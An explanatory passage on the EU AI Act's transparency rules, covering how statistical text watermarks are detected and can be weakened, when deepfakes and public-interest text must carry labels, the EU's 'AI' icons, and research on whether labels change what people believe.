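The final Code allows providers to offer detection through a cloud service that users in the Union can reach, provided that it complies with EU data protection law, including the rules on transfers to other countries. The second draft required providers to host detection in the EU or let users run it locally, and Freshfields' *EU AI Act Unpacked #33* (2026) incorrectly states that this requirement remains in the final Code.

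### How a text watermark works

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it assigns a probability to every possible next token and then picks one. *A Watermark for Large Language Models* (Kirchenbauer et al., 2023) proposed hiding a signal in these choices.

Before choosing each token, the generator uses a secret rule and the preceding text to label a share g of the vocabulary "green". It then makes the green tokens slightly more likely. Readers don't notice, since a sentence can usually continue in several ways. A detector with the rule can reconstruct the lists and count the green tokens.

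A human writer does not know the lists and will use about gT green tokens by chance in a text of T tokens. If the text contains G green tokens, the detector computes

z = (G − gT) / √(Tg(1 − g))

The z-score, z, is the number of standard deviations by which the green count, G, exceeds the count expected by chance. If half the vocabulary is green and the watermark raises the share of green tokens to 65%, the expected G in a 200-token text is 130, compared with 100 by chance, and z is 30/7.07, or about 4.2. In a 50-token text, the expected G is 32.5, compared with 25 by chance, and z is 7.5/3.54, or about 2.1.

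That difference greatly affects the risk of false accusations. About one unmarked text in sixty reaches a z of 2.1 by chance, but fewer than one in 50,000 reach 4.2. A newspaper that checked 10,000 human-written comments of 50 tokens each and treated 2.1 as proof would wrongly accuse roughly 170 people.

There is therefore a good reason to exempt text under 200 tokens, or about 150 English words. Even at 200 tokens, a detector that required a z of at least 4 would miss about 40% of watermarked texts, because the green share varies from text to text. At 400 tokens, it would miss about 2%. The glossary of the European Commission's Code likewise describes reliability at 200 tokens as basic, and anticipates a lower token threshold as methods improve. These miss rates apply to the green-list method, which is only one scheme, and the Code does not prescribe any.

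### Editing and text quality

Ordinary editing weakens the signal. If an editor replaces a third of the tokens in the 200-token example with words chosen without regard to the lists, the green share falls to about 60% and z to 2.8. The loss is often greater in practice, because each new word can also change whether the tokens after it count as green.

Watermarks in longer texts can survive paraphrasing. Kirchenbauer and colleagues had people paraphrase watermarked text for *On the Reliability of Watermarks for Large Language Models* (2023). Detecting the watermark afterwards took 800 tokens on average, at a false-positive rate of one in 100,000. That is encouraging for a long report but much less so for a social media post. Someone determined to remove a mark may damage it more than an editor would, and the Code requires signatories to assess their systems against plausible attacks of this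 kind.

Whether watermarking harms the text is disputed. The European Commission (2025) noted in the first draft that marking very short texts would reduce their quality. Some watermarks make a model favour certain "green" tokens, but some words have no good substitute. A model asked for the capital of France must answer "Paris", even if that is not a green token. A stronger preference for green tokens makes the watermark easier to detect but also pushes the model towards worse words.

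The best evidence against this objection is *Scalable watermarking for identifying large language model outputs* (2024), in which Dathathri and colleagues tested a different scheme, Google DeepMind's SynthID-Text, on nearly 20 million responses from the Gemini chatbot. Users rated watermarked and unwatermarked answers about equally. Thumbs-up ratings are a crude measure and Google was testing its own product, but a serious loss of quality in everyday answers would probably have shown up. The objection is stronger for short text and source code, which leave less freedom to vary the wording, but providers don't have to watermark either.

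### What companies have put in place

Rijsbosch, van Dijck and Kollnig (2025) examined 50 of the most widely used AI systems that generate images and found adequate marking in only a minority. Their audit is a useful baseline, but it predates the marking duty, so it cannot show how many providers comply now.

OpenAI has since adopted both layers. It combines C2PA metadata with the SynthID watermark from its competitor Google DeepMind and offers a public verification tool, according to Bristows' *The European Commission's Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content*. If more companies adopted SynthID, fact-checkers would have fewer separate systems to consult, but a weakness in the watermark would affect all of those companies.

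As a signatory, Anthropic has committed to watermarking prose answers of more than 200 tokens, which matters because its Claude models mainly write prose and code. A company's signature is a promise and provides little evidence of how well its marks survive in practice.

### Open models, privacy and missing standards

When a developer publishes a model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, anyone can run the model on their own computer and change the software around it. If that software adds the watermark, a user can remove that step. WITNESS (2026), a human rights organisation that works with video evidence, said the second draft needed strengthening in four areas, including open-weight models.

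The European Commission's final Code does little about this. It encourages developers to build the watermark into the model itself, which makes it harder to leave out, but does not require them to. Open-source providers need only state in their documentation that users should not remove metadata. Under the Guidelines, a company that builds a product on an open model is responsible for marking its output, whatever the model's developer did. This works well for commercial products but poorly against a fraudster who runs the model at home and wants to leave the marks out.

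WITNESS also objected that the second draft mentioned privacy for watermarks and logs but not for signed metadata, the most widely applicable technique. WITNESS did not think general data protection law was enough. A file that records who made it could endanger someone who publishes evidence of abuse.

The final Code tells signatories to keep privacy-sensitive information out of the metadata unless it is strictly necessary or the user asks for it, and encourages them to store any such information separately from the AI mark. The European Commission's Guidelines go further and say that providers should not process any information about the creator for marking and detection. Marking works without this information because a mark only has to show that a machine made the content.

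The lack of common tests is harder to fix. Garina (2026) points out in *The EU's AI Transparency Code of Practice, Explained* that there are no widely accepted benchmarks for marking, and that forensic detection, which looks for traces of AI in unmarked content, is not yet reliable enough to fill the gap. Without common tests, two companies can both report low error rates even if one tested its watermark against light compression and the other against heavy cropping.

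The European Commission's Code lets signatories rely on internal tests until recognised benchmarks exist, and authorities can demand the documentation. This is a reasonable start, since waiting for perfect standards would have left most content unmarked. But the Code contains no clear commitment to publish the results, although WITNESS also wanted stronger public reporting. The Code sets a date for interoperability but not for common benchmarks.

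## Visible labels for deepfakes and public-interest text

Article 50(4) requires deployers to tell people directly when AI has made or altered content. The duty covers deepfakes and text that informs the public on matters of public interest. A hidden mark does not fulfil it, because most people will never run a detector.

### What counts as a deepfake

The European Commission's Guidelines divide the Act's definition into four criteria. AI-made or AI-altered images, audio or video must meet all of them to count as a deepfake:

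1. The content appreciably resembles its subject, though it need not be identical.
2. The subject is "existing".
3. The subject is a person, object, place, entity (such as an animal) or event.
4. The content would falsely appear to a person to be authentic or truthful.

An image of a sphinx flying over the Eiffel Tower fails the second criterion. The tower exists, but the sphinx could not, so the image is unlikely to mislead anyone.

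A realistic avatar of a chief executive congratulating staff on the year's results is a deepfake, even if the results are accurate and the executive approved every word. The European Commission distinguishes authenticity, or whether content is what it purports to be, from truthfulness, or whether its facts are right. The video falsely appears authentic because it looks like a recording of a real person speaking and isn't one.

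An AI-generated product image is a deepfake if it misleads buyers about the product, for instance by making a sofa look better than the one in the shop. An advert showing a real car against an AI-generated mountain road is not a deepfake, as long as it doesn't mislead people about the car.

A film that uses AI to make an actor look thirty years younger also meets the definition of a deepfake, because the actor's appearance is essential to what the audience perceives. However, a lighter disclosure rule applies to the film because it is a creative work. An AI-generated prairie behind unaltered actors does not meet the definition.

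The deployer's intent is irrelevant, so a company must label a video that would fool people even if it never meant to fool anyone. The European Commission applies a stricter test to deepfakes than to chatbots, where it considers what an average member of the audience would notice. A deepfake may need a label if just one part of the foreseeable audience, such as children or elderly people, would take it for real. Deployers do not have to account for everyone who might be forwarded the content, so a company that shows a video only in its staff newsletter can judge it by how staff would see it.

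Small edits usually don't create a deepfake, but this depends on the context. Removing a passer-by from a hotel advert probably changes nothing important, while using AI to substantially edit the background of a news photograph may create a deepfake, because readers rely on the photograph as a record of what was there.

### Can a person who never existed be "existing"?

Suppose a charity's appeal uses a photorealistic, AI-generated picture of a child crying in the rubble of a bombed street, and neither the child nor the street is real. The Guidelines require only that a subject "can plausibly exist or could have plausibly existed", so the child meets the second criterion and the charity probably has to label the picture.

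The European Commission bases its argument on the rule's purpose, which is to reduce deception, and donors are deceived whether or not the picture matches a real child. The wording also offers some support, because an invented face resembles existing persons in the general sense that it looks human.

The objection is that the legislators wrote "existing", not "realistic". On the Commission's reading, the word excludes little besides things like dragons and flying humans, which would normally fail the fourth criterion anyway because they mislead nobody. The reading also fits awkwardly with how the Commission tells deployers to judge resemblance, which is by comparing the content with the subject it simulates, because an invented child has no real counterpart. The law firm Greenberg Traurig, writing about the draft version, called the Commission's reading "an expanded reading of deepfakes".

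The objection seems to fit the Act's text better, while the Commission's reading seems to fit its purpose better. Only the Court of Justice can settle the matter, most likely after a company challenges a fine and a national court refers the question. Until then, a deployer that relies on the narrow reading takes a real risk, because the authorities will probably start from the Guidelines.

### The lighter rule for creative works

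If a deepfake forms part of an evidently artistic, creative, satirical, fictional or analogous work, the deployer only has to disclose that the work contains a deepfake, in a way that does not spoil the work. Under the European Commission's Code, the disclosure can appear in a film's opening credits, or on a gallery's entrance ticket or in its exhibition leaflet. On a website, the label can appear beside the video instead of on it.

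The Code also mentions end credits. This is hard to reconcile with its requirement that people learn of the deepfake by their first exposure, since end credits appear after the film. For ordinary recorded video, the European Commission's first draft allowed a notice in the end credits only alongside another form of disclosure.

The word "evidently" means that the audience must be able to recognise the kind of work from its style, where it appears or what people expect there. An image that puts a politician in an absurd scene to mock a policy qualifies as satire, but an image falsely suggesting that a celebrity did something, with no satirical or fictional purpose, does not. If a work is both creative and informative, the European Commission says the informative side prevails and the standard label is necessary. This is particularly relevant to documentary makers.

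The lighter rule excludes content that is exclusively commercial and recognisable as such, even though almost every advert involves creative choices. The European Commission gives two examples: a teleshopping-style video in which simulated consumers use a product, and a video in which a synthetic influencer tests one. Both persuade because viewers treat the demonstration as evidence about the product, but the demonstration is fabricated. An advert that is plainly a short work of fiction might still qualify for the lighter rule. An advert with talking mice needs no label because it isn't a deepfake.

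### When text needs a label

The duty for text applies only if the text meets three conditions.

The text must be *published*, meaning that a fairly large and indeterminate number of unrelated people can read it. Text behind a paywall can still count. Text on company intranets, in private correspondence or in small closed chat groups does not count as published, and neither does a news summary that a chatbot shows only to the person who asked for it.

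It must aim to *inform the public* by communicating knowledge, opinions or facts, which excludes fantasy novels.

The text must also concern a *matter of public interest*. The European Commission interprets this broadly, to include health, consumer safety, the environment and any economic or cultural development that may be a subject of public debate. Its examples include a lifestyle article comparing diets for a particular disease, an investor report on a listed company's website, and a storm warning on social media. Ordinary product descriptions do not qualify, but those that make health or sustainability claims may.

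Much of the text that meets these conditions is exempt. Text needs no label if it has undergone human review or editorial control and a person or organisation holds editorial responsibility for publishing it. The reviewer must know the subject and examine the substance, and the European Commission treats fact-checking as the minimum. A spelling check, a check by a second AI system or an editorial policy that nobody applies is not enough. The name and contact details of whoever is responsible should be easy for the public to find.

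Consider a local newspaper that uses AI to summarise its reporter's article about a town council decision:

- **The summary goes online unreviewed.** It needs a label, even though a human wrote the original article.
- **An editor checks the summary against the facts and approves it.** It needs no label, provided that the newspaper takes editorial responsibility.
- **After the editor signs off, an AI tool rewrites the summary for mobile readers.** The exemption lapses, because the editor never approved the new wording. The newspaper must label the summary, or presumably have an editor review it again before publication.

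The provider of an automatic translation tool does not have to mark its output. But the European Commission lists an AI translation of a human-written article as exempt from labelling when a person has reviewed it, which implies that an unreviewed translation needs a label. A newspaper that automatically translates and publishes its political coverage without review may therefore have to label the translations.

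The exemption is also difficult to police. The European Commission's first draft of the Code required signatories to record the date of each approval and identify the approved version. Under the final Code, media companies can rely on their existing procedures, and other signatories need a general policy but no record of individual reviews. This spares small publishers a lot of paperwork, but an authority investigating a suspicious article may find only a description of the usual review process, with no record that anyone reviewed that article.

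### The EU icons and where they go

The Code's labels use the capital letters "AI" as their main visual element. The European Commission provides three free icons: "AI generated", "AI modified", and a basic "AI" icon to which deployers can add their own text or an interactive layer. Signatories may design an equivalent label, but it must feature the letters in English unless national language law prevents this. The Commission states that using an icon does not by itself prove compliance, according to CADE's *EU publishes icons for labelling AI-generated content*, a summary by a digital-policy project.

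The label should normally be part of the content itself, so that it travels with a copy. The other placement rules depend on the medium:

| Content | First label | Later labels |
|---|---|---|
| Image | On the image, clear of overlays, for example in the top right corner | None needed if the label stays visible |
| Video | At the beginning | At regular intervals where possible, and at least after interruptions such as advertising breaks |
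| Audio | A short spoken disclaimer, plus an icon if there is a screen | Reminders at regular intervals where appropriate, and at least after interruptions |
| Text | At the top, near the headline or in the opening colophon | None specified |
| Deepfake used only inside an organisation | In the interface or room, before people see it | None specified |

Repeating the label informs viewers who join late and makes it more likely that a short clip cut from a long video will still contain a label, though an editor can deliberately choose a segment without one. The European Commission encourages but does not require signatories to keep the label on screen throughout a deepfake, which would largely solve this problem.

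The Commission tested several icon designs on people in multiple member states. All were highly noticeable, but those with a word such as "modified" did significantly better on noticeability and clarity. The annex to the Code doesn't include sample sizes, scores or whether participants saw the icons while scrolling through a feed, where people are most likely to miss them. The Commission has promised to publish the study later. The Code only encourages signatories to add the word. A bare "AI" is enough, although the test suggests that people understand it less well.

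The first draft was more prescriptive. It required every signatory to classify content as either fully AI-generated or AI-assisted, and its examples of AI-assisted content included beauty filters that change a person's apparent age. The European Commission announced in March 2026 that the second draft had dropped this classification, which remains only as a choice between two optional icons. The first draft also let signatories use national abbreviations such as "KI" or "IA", and set separate rules for audio shorter than 30 seconds. The final version is stricter on text, because the Commission had originally allowed the icon to appear after the closing sentence.

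### Do labels change what people believe?

In *The continued influence of AI-generated deepfake videos despite transparency warnings*, Clark and Lewandowsky (2026) tested whether people disregard a deepfake once they know it is one. In their second experiment, 275 Americans watched a fictional local official, apparently filmed in secret, admit to taking a bribe. Some first read a warning that the video "has been identified and flagged as a deepfake video". A control group saw a version in which noise from a slot machine drowned out the confession. Everyone then rated the official's guilt from −3 (definitely not guilty) to +3 (definitely guilty), with the midpoint labelled "impossible to say".

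| What participants saw | Average guilt rating |
|---|---|
| Deepfake, no warning | 2.14 |
| Deepfake, general warning that deepfakes exist | 0.73 |
| Deepfake, warning about this video | 0.62 |
| Control video, confession inaudible | −0.29 |

The specific warning clearly reduced the deepfake's effect, but more than a third of the effect remained. That fraction is a rough estimate because each group had only 34 to 48 people. The first experiment, with 175 participants, showed the same pattern, with people who had received the warning rating the official's guilt at 0.87 on average, compared with −0.40 in the control group. In the third experiment, 223 people in the UK watched a vegan influencer confess to eating meat, and those who knew the video was fake still leaned towards believing the confession. The effect persisted even among participants who said they believed the warning.

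Clark and Lewandowsky acknowledge an important weakness in these results. The official was fictional, so participants may have treated the video as part of the story they had to judge rather than as a fake they should ignore.

Spearing, Norgard and colleagues (2026), in *Credibility attacks do not enhance the impact of deepfake warnings*, partly addressed this. They gave 1,250 people in the UK a written briefing about a hit-and-run accident, so they had other information to rely on. Most then watched a deepfake witness accuse a politician of being the driver. A warning that the content was "likely to be false" lowered ratings of the politician's guilt, but they were still higher than those from people who had read only the briefing. However, the case was fictional, and real voters usually know something about the politician.

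Both warnings were also stronger than the EU Code's label, which only discloses that AI was involved. Participants read them as full sentences before the video, and Spearing and colleagues' warning cast doubt on the content as well as its origin. A small icon in the corner would probably do less to reduce a deepfake's influence.

Studies of labels closer to those on social media find modest effects. In two experiments, *Labeling AI-generated media online* found that labels on AI-generated images reduced belief in the claims they implied by 0.21 and 0.25 standard deviations. The larger effect would move a typical viewer from the middle of the unlabelled group to about its 40th percentile. Effects on willingness to share the posts were smaller, at 0.15 and 0.11. For video, *How AI-Generated Content Shapes User Trust* found that labels made content seem less authentic but did not directly change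 trust or the intention to share it.

Labels can also reduce trust in accurate content. *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content* (2025) reports this effect for text in a probability sample of UK adults, although the broader effects were limited. A publisher with an accurate AI-written storm warning therefore has a good reason to pay someone to review it and avoid the label. This incentive for human review may be one of the more useful consequences of the rule for text.

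Labelling some content may also make unlabelled content look more trustworthy. *EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence That AI Disclosure Shapes Face Evaluation* (2026) reviews earlier research showing that when only some items carry a credibility warning, the others gain credibility, even after researchers explain the labelling policy. The evidence for this "implied truth effect" comes from warnings about disputed content, so the effect may be weaker for a neutral AI label. But Article 50(4) creates the conditions for it, because much AI-made content will lawfully carry no label.

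### Content that nobody has to label

The main criticism of Article 50(4) is that it burdens honest organisations and misses the people most likely to deceive. Someone acting in a personal capacity who makes a fake video of a minister resigning has no duty to label it, and neither does a platform that merely hosts it. A fraudster who earns a regular income from cloned voices probably counts as a deployer, but is unlikely to tell victims that the voices are fake.

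One reply is that the provider's marking duty applies whether or not the uploader is honest. If the fake resignation came from a commercial generator, it should contain a machine-readable mark, which a platform could read and use to show viewers a notice. This is a good reply for casual users of mainstream tools, but it fails if the mark doesn't survive, the platform doesn't look for it, or the uploader runs an open model without marking.

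The other reply relies on the Digital Services Act, which requires very large platforms and search engines to assess and reduce the systemic risks of their services. Article 35(1)(k) lists prominent markings on deceptive images, audio and video as one possible measure. The European Commission points out that this covers fakes made with any tool, not just AI, and applies to the companies that spread them. However, it does not require them to label every deepfake, and it does not apply to smaller platforms or messaging services.

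In its non-binding Guidelines, the European Commission encourages platforms to preserve marks and labels and help users detect AI content, but the AI Act does not require this of platforms that only pass on other people's content. The Commission would also like platforms to offer a labelling option when people upload content, which professional deployers could use to meet their own duty on that platform. Such tools help people who want to comply. The replies show that the EU has other instruments for dealing with people who do not, but they do not show that it has closed the gap.

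A label does not make an unlawful deepfake lawful either. Deployers must still respect data protection, copyright and people's rights over their own face and voice, and a misleading advert is still misleading when labelled. The AI Act's new ban on non-consensual sexual imagery has applied since 2 December 2026, and labelling such an image as AI-generated is no defence.
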